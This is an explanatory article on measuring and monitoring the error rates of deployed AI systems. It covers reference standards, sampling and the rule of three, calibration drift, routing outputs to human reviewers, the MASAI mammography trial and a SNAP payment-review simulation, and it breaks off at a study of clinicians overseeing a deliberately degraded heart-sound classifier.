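It is best to define errors before anyone sees the results, because people are tempted to excuse mistakes afterwards. The definition can greatly change the error count. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, tested a Google system that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes and had screened about 600,000 patients. In their sample, the system graded four severe cases as moderate. These count as four grading errors but no missed referrals, because the clinics also refer moderate cases to a specialist. The decision rule should use the number of missed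 referrals, because a patient who isn't referred could lose their sight.

The standard of truth should, if possible, include evidence that the system did not have. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for disease around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the researchers either compared the AI with a person's reading of the same image or did not make clear where the right answers came from. A person's reading is a poor standard here because X-rays miss much of this disease. When researchers compared X-rays with tissue from cadavers, single digital X-rays revealed only 27% of the diseased roots.

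One family of commercial products found 92.3% of the disease that people had marked on the same images, but only 47.9% of the disease that experts found when they read three-dimensional scans blind. Differences between product versions or patients may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would have badly overestimated the product.

Sometimes the best standard available is another person's opinion. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends describing the result of a comparison with that opinion as agreement, not as sensitivity or specificity. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, adds that researchers should report how well the human judges agree with each other. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a case in which two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth, so no system could have agreed with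 both of them on more than 78%.

Whoever judges the cases should not know what the system answered. An expert who knows that the system cleared a scan may, because of automation bias, look at it less carefully and miss some of the errors they are supposed to count.

### Drawing the sample

Brant and colleagues' study is a good model for sampling. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from everything the system had processed, and three eye specialists graded each one. Across 4,537 patients at 45 sites in India, the system detected 97% of severe cases.

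That figure applies to one product in one set of clinics. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several products for the same disease, also in India, and their sensitivity ranged from about 60% to 98%. According to Baser, draft FDA guidance recommends that developers of AI devices test them at three or more US sites in different regions. Such testing makes a vendor's figures more informative, but a buyer's hospital may not resemble any of the test sites.

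Test cases are often easier than real ones. Brant and colleagues counted only images on which all three specialists reached a consensus, and the images they left out were probably harder for the system too. The mix of cases also matters. In one study that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, AI found about a third of dental lesions smaller than a millimetre but at least 80% of those between one and five millimetres. A test set with mostly large lesions would make that system look much more accurate than it would be in a clinic that sees mostly small ones.

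Another common mistake is to follow up only the cases the system flags. In the earlier screening example, a hospital that followed up only the flagged cases would not find the three ill people the system had cleared, so it might conclude that the system misses nobody.

*Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a 2026 review of tests for thyroid lumps, found that incomplete follow-up was the most common source of bias in the studies it covered. Generally, only patients who had surgery had a tissue diagnosis, so the reported performance of AI models is likely to be optimistic, according to the review. Checking for misses can reveal many. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments, 3,180 of 5,433 sepsis cases had no alert.

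Checking every cleared case is usually too expensive, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many were missed. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* reports a study of heart disease in children in which every child who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did a random sample of those who screened negative. Experts read the scans blind, and the researchers then estimated how many of the remaining children had the disease.

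An analyst who samples flagged and cleared cases at different rates has to correct for the difference, as *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* explains. Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 cases. A hospital checks all 500 and finds 200 true cases, then checks a random 950 of the 9,500 cleared cases and finds five more. Because the hospital checked only a tenth of the cleared cases, those five misses represent about 50, so the system found about 200 of 250 true cases, or 80%. Without the correction, the hospital would calculate 200 of 205, or 98%.

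### The rule of three

Even if a sample contains no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. The rule of three estimates the 95% upper limit on the error rate as about 3/n when there are no errors in n independent cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a particular complication and might think they never would. They advised using it for samples of more than 30.

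The formula comes from asking how bad a system could be and still produce a clean sample by luck. If the true error rate is p, the chance that one output is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n outputs in a row are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the error rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table applies the rule to 10,000 outputs that a system has marked "clear".

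| Cases checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible misses among 10,000 "clear" outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,300 | 0.23% | 23 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If a hospital re-reads 300 cleared scans and finds nothing wrong, there could still be about 100 misses among the 10,000. The system in the screening example that cleared everybody would miss just as many, so 300 clean re-readings are barely enough to show that a system is better than useless. It takes about 1,300 clean cases to show that an error rate is below 0.23%, the break-even point in the worked example for the decision rule.

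These limits hold only if the people re-reading the scans catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit on the miss rate after 300 clean re-readings rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The cases must also be independent. Ten scans from each of 30 patients provide less information than one scan from each of 300, because a system that misreads one scan of a patient may well misread the others.

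Even a system with a low error rate can fail to produce a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is 0.05%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 cases is about 22%. With one error in the sample, the upper limit on the error rate becomes about 4.7/n, and with two it becomes about 6.3/n. A team that wants to show a rate below 0.1% should therefore plan to check more than 3,000 cases, since a single error raises the number needed to about 4,700.

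Lawyers use the same kind of sampling when they search large collections of documents for evidence. The law firm Sidley reports that an order in a patent dispute over neck-worn fans required one side to do "elusion testing", which means reviewing a random sample of the documents it had left out. Such a sample may give only a rough estimate. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded documents and conclude that the whole discard pile probably contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents.

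When measuring how often a system misses true cases, n is the number of true cases in the sample, not the number of outputs. Brant and colleagues report that the system referred every patient with severe disease, but their sample contained only 146 such patients, so the upper limit on the miss rate is about 2%. They estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease since 2019. If it missed 2% of severe cases, it would have failed to refer about 450 people.

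### What an average can hide

The rule of three also applies within each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If a hospital checks 3,000 outputs and finds no errors, the upper limit on the overall error rate is 0.1%. But a group that makes up 5% of its patients contributes only about 150 of those outputs, so the limit for that group is 2%. The hospital can check a larger share of the outputs for small groups, provided it corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate.

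A subgroup can also be a type of question. Baser cites software that extracted cancer stages from medical records. Its accuracy was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases found with the share of findings that are right. The software scored 0.89 on the extent of the main tumour but 0.24 on whether the cancer had spread to distant organs. The average, about 0.57, would mislead anyone who needed to know whether the cancer had spread.

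*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives a similar example from government. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that members of the UK Parliament had asked the Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations. About 70% of its labels matched those of human coders, but for questions about public lands, only 40 of 480 did. Anyone using the labels to study parliamentary interest in public lands would have been badly misled, despite the 70% overall accuracy.

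Errors in the standard of truth can hide differences between groups too. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, gives the example of a disease that doctors underdiagnose in some patients. For those patients, a system that repeats the doctors' mistakes will seem more accurate than one that finds the disease. Checking a sample of each group against a better test can reveal such errors.

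### Different answers from the same model

Yorke's main experiment tested whether the way people set up a language model changes its results. Some configurations, for instance, left out the examples in the prompt or asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different configurations. For 17.9%, some configurations matched the human coders and others did not.

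Two configurations can therefore have the same error rate but make different errors. If a benefits office rewrites its system's prompt, the error rate could stay the same while wrongful refusals replace harmless mistakes. To notice this, the office would need to check which outputs changed as well as how many were wrong.

Yorke also ran one configuration five times without changing anything. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the labels, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once, even though the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. Running each sampled case several times shows how much the answers vary. If they vary a lot, the error rate from a single run depends partly on chance.

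Consistent answers can still be wrong. All eight configurations agreed on 908 questions, but their shared answer differed from the human coders' on 191 of them (21%). Every configuration used the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

Leaving out the disputed questions also made the system look better. The standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels changed, because the remaining questions were easier. An organisation could fairly quote the higher figure if the system handled only the undisputed questions and people handled the other 291, but 69.6% is the right figure if the system handles every question.

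The experiment covered one task and one model, which newer models have long since surpassed. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, since some questions fit more than one topic. Yorke originally tested 17 configurations but lost some of the data and could analyse only eight. The repeat runs came about five months later, and the provider may have updated the model in between. The alternative configurations disagreed with the standard one on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, compared with 2.8% between repeat runs, but some of that difference could be due to the time between runs. The experiment is good evidence that configurations with similar accuracy can give different answers, though it gives only a weak indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

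### How error rates drift

A system's results can change even if nobody alters it. Many medical systems predict a patient's risk of some event, and their predictions can get worse in two ways. The system may become worse at ranking patients by risk, an ability that specialists call discrimination and usually measure with the AUC. Or its calibration may decay, meaning that the risks it predicts no longer match how often the event happens. If a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the event.

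A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If it doubled every patient's estimated risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a ward that responds to any estimate above 20% would start responding to patients whose real risk was just over 10%. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from elsewhere. The model's AUC was close to 0.90, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

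*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. One measure of calibration was the slope, which is 1 when the predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. A slope below 1 means the system's high risk estimates tend to be too high and its low ones too low. Each cell in the table gives the result before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

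| What the system predicts | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration clearly worsened within six months, while the AUC hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem later. The fourth system is a partial exception, because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and its slope fell less than the others'. The slope and the AUC use different scales, so a bigger fall in the slope does not by itself mean that calibration suffered more, and the order in which the two fell is more useful than the size of each fall.

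Calibration decayed more when data were missing or late, and the decay was more closely associated with these problems than with changes in the patients. This doesn't prove that the data problems caused the decay, and all four systems came from one organisation. But missing data are easy to monitor, and a hospital can see them immediately, whereas it may have to wait up to eight weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

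Using a system can also distort the evidence about it. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm in the records. Kopanitsa notes that this makes later outcomes hard to interpret. Monitoring missing data avoids the problem but cannot replace a count of errors.

A much larger study shows that drift is not inevitable. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) used 27.8 million observations from 2016 to 2021 to examine a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Performance did not change significantly in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic. Over the whole period, however, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which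 meant about 18,288 more false alarms. The AUC stayed stable, but the predictions became unreliable for the patients at highest risk.

Most of the extra false alarms probably came from a fall in the base rate, the share of patients who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. Using the formula given earlier and the score's original sensitivity and specificity, that fall alone would reduce the share of correct alarms to about 15%. The score always flagged the top tenth of patients, so when fewer patients had the outcome, more of those it flagged were false alarms. Retraining the model might not have helped much, but flagging fewer patients might have.

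Drift can also build up over years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on data from intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised about seven more false alarms than in the original period. Only about 11 in every 100 patients had sepsis, so one extra missed case is substantial.

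How often to repeat the measurement depends on what might change. After a software update, a team can run the new version on a fixed set of cases and compare it with the old one. *AEGIS*, a 2026 system for managing updates to medical AI, does this with records from 4,067 patients. In its sepsis example, it rejects a new version if sensitivity falls below 65%. Setting the limit in advance prevents a team from finding reasons to accept a disappointing result.

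But a fixed set cannot show whether the hospital's patients, scanners or record-keeping have changed. Detecting such changes requires fresh samples, like the ones Brant and colleagues drew each quarter. At 400 cases a quarter, a hospital that found no errors would need nearly two years to show that its error rate was below 0.1%, and by then the rate might have changed. The hospital could take a larger sample straight after a major change and use the smaller quarterly samples to look for a sudden rise in errors.

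## Choosing which outputs a person reads

If checking is worthwhile but reviewers have time for only some of the outputs, an organisation needs a routing rule to decide which outputs go to a reviewer and which take effect unread. Reviewers could read a random sample, the outputs to which the system assigns the lowest confidence, those where a mistake would do most harm, or those from groups with little evidence of the system's accuracy.

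In a hypothetical example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers have time to read 2,000 and catch 80% of the errors they read. The system gives each output a confidence score, and the 2,000 outputs with the lowest scores contain 70% of the errors.

| | Random 2,000 | Least certain 2,000 | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the outputs read | 40 | 140 | 200 |
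| Errors caught | 32 | 112 | 160 |
| Errors read but missed | 8 | 28 | 40 |
| Errors never read | 160 | 60 | 0 |
| Total errors left | 168 | 88 | 40 |

For the same amount of reading, sending reviewers the least certain outputs catches three and a half times as many errors as sending them a random sample. This still misses 88 errors, 60 of them in outputs that no reviewer read. Better training could help reviewers catch at most the other 28. To catch the 60, the organisation has to read more outputs or choose them differently.

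### Reading everything or a random sample

Reading every output puts every error in front of a reviewer, even if nobody knows where the errors are. In the example, this means reading 10,000 outputs instead of only the least certain 2,000. That is five times as much work, and the reviewers would have to be just as careful with the larger number. If the extra work cut their catch rate from 80% to 56%, they would catch 112 errors, the same number as if they had read only the 2,000. They would also have more chances to change correct outputs into wrong ones.

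Reviewers may read less carefully when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review then becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful. It cites a report that an AI coding system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed software changes a week, all subject to human review, though that figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads them.

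A random sample prevents little harm, but it is the best way to measure the error rate. Reviewers who read only the least certain outputs would find that up to 7% were wrong, even though the rate across all outputs is 2%. They would also learn nothing about the outputs they never read. A random 400 of the 8,000 unread outputs would contain three errors on average, and at least one about 95% of the time. It makes sense to reserve some of the reviewers' time for a random sample, even if most of it goes to outputs more likely to be wrong.

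### Reading the least certain outputs

Many systems calculate a probability for each possible answer, and the highest probability can serve as the confidence score. To route by confidence, a team sets a threshold and sends every output that scores below it to a reviewer. Coverage is the share of outputs above the threshold, which the system handles without review.

To choose the threshold, the team needs a sample of outputs for which it knows the right answers. It can then plot the error rate among the unread outputs against coverage, which gives a risk–coverage curve. The table shows points on such a curve for the invented example, in which each review costs $20.

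| Outputs read, least certain first | Extra errors caught | Cost per extra error caught | Errors still unread | Error rate among unread outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 80 | $250 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Next 1,000 | 32 | $625 | 60 | 0.75% |
| Next 2,000 | 24 | $1,667 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Last 6,000 | 24 | $5,000 | 0 | none unread |

Each batch has a smaller share of wrong outputs than the one before, so catching another error costs more. If a wrong output does $1,000 of harm, the organisation should stop reading after 2,000 outputs. If it does $10,000 of harm, it is worth reading every output, provided reviewers rarely change correct outputs to wrong ones.

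All this depends on the errors being concentrated among the least certain outputs, and a system's accuracy does not show whether they are. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared two ways of sorting 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal. A single model was right 96.6% of the time and a combination of two models 97.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But when the images were ranked from most to least confident, the single model made its first error after the top 18.3%, and the combination after the top 72.8%.

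A laboratory would still have reasons to hesitate over the combination. It missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single model, and the risk–coverage curve weights a missed abnormality and a false alarm equally. Nearly three-quarters of the cells were abnormal, whereas most cells in real screening are normal. Albzour and Lam also found the 72.8% point using the correct answers, so they warn against using it as a threshold in a clinic.

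*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in a test of 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To be confident that the system and its reviewers together would be right 76% of the time, a hospital would need to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not know that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more of the clinicians' time.

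Chatrath and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the whole arrangement as follows:

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy of unread outputs + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of outputs after review

In the invented example this is 0.8 × 99.25% + 0.2 × 98.6%, or 99.12%, which matches the 88 remaining errors. The formula can also be used to find the minimum catch rate reviewers need. If the organisation wants 99% accuracy, it can tolerate 100 errors. Since 60 are in outputs nobody reads, reviewers can miss at most 40 of the 140 they see, which means catching at least 100, or about 71%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this minimum when the reviewers' catch rate is only an assumption.

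They also warn that the cases a system is unsure about may be harder for people too. A catch rate measured on ordinary outputs may therefore be too high for uncertain ones. In the example, though, the catch rate on the least certain outputs would have to fall below 23% before reading them caught fewer errors than reading a random sample with the original 80% catch rate.

Finding a likely error is also different from correcting it. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) took the 10% of outputs where a text-classification model had the lowest confidence and averaged its answers with those of a second model. This improved the results in most tests but worsened them on one collection of texts. A model made these corrections, but people can also make false corrections.

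Testing a threshold on the same cases used to choose it can make it look better than it is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another. It also recommends reporting how many cases go to reviewers, how long the reviews take and how many critical errors remain in the cases the system accepts. Accuracy on accepted cases means little without coverage, the share of cases accepted, because almost any system can look accurate if it accepts only the easiest few.

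### Calibration and confident errors

Confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still rank outputs well. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence in outputs that are right 90% of the time, and 95% confidence in outputs that are right 60% of the time. A rule to review everything below 90% would send nothing to the reviewers. But the less reliable outputs have the lower score, so a team that had measured the error rates could set the threshold at 97% and find most of the errors.

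In Albzour and Lam's study, the combination was better than the single model at ranking its errors as less certain, but it was worse calibrated. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for the single model. The researchers had already improved the calibration of both with temperature scaling, which rescales a model's confidence using a single number fitted to cases with known answers. For a single model sorting images into two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help reviewers find errors that rank among the model's most confident answers.

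Some scores are also poor guides to ranking. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) found that the raw probability a language model gave for its answer was poorly suited to routing answers by threshold.

Routing by confidence misses the errors that a system makes with high confidence. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, looked for such errors in about a million past breast scans from Norway. The 70% of scans that the AI scored as most likely to be normal included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8%. A rule that sent reviewers only the other 30% of scans would have missed all 107, including 12 that both radiologists had given at least an intermediate suspicion score.

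The same low-scoring scans included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%), which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening but before the next one is due. The radiologists had not found these cancers either, and some may not have been visible yet, so it is unclear how many another reader would have caught. When Hovda and colleagues counted only the lowest-scoring 50% of scans, the figures fell to 21 screen-detected and 342 interval cancers. A more cautious threshold therefore reduces confident errors but may not eliminate them.

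It can help to estimate a model's certainty separately from its answer. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Dutch researchers did this because a model's estimate of the chance of cancer does not always show how reliable that estimate is. They used half of 41,469 past scans to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The model's AUC was 0.96 on scans rated certain and 0.87 on those rated uncertain. It would have missed one cancer detected at screening on a scan rated certain. Because the study used past scans, it could not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the uncertain ones.

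### Grave consequences and thin evidence

An output that is less likely to be wrong can be more worth reading if an error in it would do much more harm. Suppose one output has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would do $500 of harm, while another has a 1% chance and an error would do $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $50 for the first and $1,000 for the second. A reviewer with time for only one should therefore read the second, provided they are about equally likely to catch either error, even though routing by confidence would put the first ahead. This calculation requires good calibration because it uses the actual chance of an error as well as the ranking.

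Sending the outputs with the most serious consequences to a person fails if the error itself makes a serious case look harmless. If a hospital has a doctor read only the scans on which its AI finds a brain haemorrhage, the doctor won't see the scans on which the AI misses one, which is the most dangerous error. It is safer to judge the stakes from information that does not depend on the system's answer, such as the patient's symptoms. The US rule on machine translation works similarly, because staff can tell that a document is a surgical consent form before anyone translates it.

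A system's confidence may be especially misleading for groups about which there is little evidence, so these groups need separate attention. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of images and text. Leaving out uncertain predictions raised average accuracy on all five, but it often helped the least accurate group less than the others. On a task that involved judging how two sentences were related, keeping only the half of predictions the model was most confident about raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On another task, the worst group's accuracy fell as more predictions were left out, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident.

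Their chest X-ray example suggests how this can happen. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then clear, with high confidence, patients who have fluid but no tube and may still need treatment. Jones and colleagues found that routing by confidence helped every group after they trained the models to have similar accuracy across groups. That training requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

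Another example is women who have had breast surgery or have clips in their breasts from an earlier biopsy. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers in such women that screening had missed. The AI rated eight of the scans low risk, nine intermediate and one elevated, and it marked the right place in only three. Eighteen cases are too few to show whether the tool works worse for these women than for others, and that uncertainty is a reason for a person to read more of their scans.

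A hospital could have a person read every output from such a group until it has enough results to estimate the group's error rate. This fails if the hospital does not record who belongs to the group, or if the real problem affects only some of its members. The extra reading may also delay the group's results and lead to more false corrections, so the hospital should set a sample size at which it will reconsider whether to continue.

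### Learning when to hand over a case

A blurred photograph may confuse a person as much as a machine, so sending it to a reviewer may waste time. Learning-to-defer methods therefore consider both how likely the system is to be wrong and how well the person would do. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being right on one case and the reviewer 72%, while on another case the system has an 85% chance and the reviewer 99%. Routing by confidence sends the first case to the reviewer, although the second would benefit more from review.

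*To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) cites work from 2018 and 2020 that trained the system together with its rule for handing cases to people. Later methods account for reviewers' limited time, since handing over another case is a greater burden when a queue has already formed. The paper considers a system that learns while in use and gets delayed feedback, and only on the cases it sends to people. Such a system may learn little about its mistakes on the cases it keeps, which is another reason to have people read a random sample.

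These methods also need data that many organisations do not have. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that training examples record both the right answer and what each expert said, and that conditions stay the same. If an experienced reviewer leaves, the system may keep sending the same kinds of cases to a replacement who handles them badly. The paper also warns that error rates may differ between groups and that it may be unclear who is accountable for a shared decision. For a team without records of its reviewers' answers, a simple confidence threshold is a more practical place to start.

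### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence on routing in real use comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the group's scans. If the software failed to analyse a scan, two radiologists read it.

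This differs from routing by uncertainty because the second radiologist read the scans most likely to show cancer, whether or not the AI was sure about them. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found no fall in the cancer detection rate.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

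| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether this would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*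 nevertheless presents the result as showing a reduction.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, whereas the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. Finding more cancers helps patients only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. Most of the additional ones were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade early cancers, which are least likely to need treatment, did not increase. This suggests that many of the extra detections were useful, but only longer follow-up can show how much they helped.

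These results can't be credited to routing alone, because the AI also helped radiologists read the scans. A radiologist still read every scan and could see the AI's risk score. On scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after examining the scan themselves. Most scans had one reader instead of two, which would normally be expected to reduce the number of cancers found, so the scores and marks probably explain much of the increase. A trial that used the scores for routing but hid both the scores and the marks from radiologists could separate the effects.

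In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the researchers are running the same AI on the control group's scans to study how it affects radiologists' reading. Until those results are available, a hospital should not assume that using the scores without the marks would bring the same benefits.

The radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. The AI labelled about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women. Without the radiologists' judgement, the 44% cut in reading might have come with many more false alarms. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about systems that clear scans without any human reader.

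The results may not apply everywhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also collected no data on ethnicity, so it could not compare results between ethnic groups.

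### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

AI can also direct reviewers to people's mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate, which counts overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits, reaches 6%. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but they cannot afford to check every detail of every case.

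The study compares three ways of using the reviewers' time. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In the second, a language model reads each file and flags specific problems, such as wages that do not match a payslip. The third combines the two. Reviewers first check the flagged problems, in order of the case's risk, and then search the cases with no flags.

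Chohlas-Wood looked at 27 states and other jurisdictions with error rates of at least 6%. The combined approach brought 26 below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combined approach.

The household records, their errors and the risk model are real, but no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood created the flags by taking errors that auditors had found, randomly leaving some out and adding false ones. The table lists the main assumptions and the effect of changing each one separately. "Cost ratio" means the cost of using risk scores alone divided by the cost of the combined approach.

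| Assumption | Value used | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that AI can detect from the file | Typing mistakes, for example, but not undeclared jobs | AI alone succeeds in 14 to 27 places |
| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | 80% | At 60%, AI alone succeeds in 17 places |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 80% | Not tested separately |
| Chance that a reviewer corrects a real flagged error | 80% | At 60%, the combined approach succeeds in 24 places |
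| Chance that a search without a flag corrects the errors in one part of a case | 50% | At 80%, the cost ratio falls to 2.8 |
| Time to check a flag | 5 minutes | At 10 minutes, the cost ratio falls to 4.2 |
| Time to search one part of a case without a flag | 10 minutes | At 5 minutes, the cost ratio falls to 3.5 |
| Cost of a reviewer's time | $40 an hour | All costs change in proportion |

Part of the sevenfold saving comes directly from assuming that checks of flagged problems are quicker and more successful. The study found that the combined approach remained cheaper in most places under each change it tested, but it did not test several unfavourable changes together or include the cost of building the AI system.

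The share of flags that point to real errors may matter most. At 80%, reviewers spend about six minutes checking flags for each real error they see. At 20%, they would spend 25 minutes, and much of the saving could disappear. False flags could also delay payments or lead staff to ask families for more documents, and the simulation did not measure these effects. A state could estimate the share cheaply by running the AI on a few hundred old cases that auditors have already checked.

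The simulation also shows how a routing rule can keep reviewers from seeing errors. In the combined approach, reviewers who checked a flag did not search the rest of that case. Letting them search the unflagged parts too brought all 27 places below the threshold, including Washington, D.C., where the original version had narrowly failed. This alternative usually cost more.

States already have a way to find errors that both the AI and the reviewers miss. Each month they draw a random sample of households for federal quality control, and auditors re-examine the files and interview the families again. This can uncover an undeclared job, which an AI could not flag because it would not appear in the documents. Chohlas-Wood used records from these audits to train the risk model and run the simulation.

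## How often reviewers catch the machine's errors

The worked examples assumed that a reviewer catches 60% or 80% of the errors they read. When doctors in experiments received wrong AI advice, they reached the right answer in only about 20% to 65% of cases, depending on the task and their experience. In one experiment, they also changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the worked examples assumed.

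### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced. They all read beforehand that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that they got worse with each block of ten recordings.

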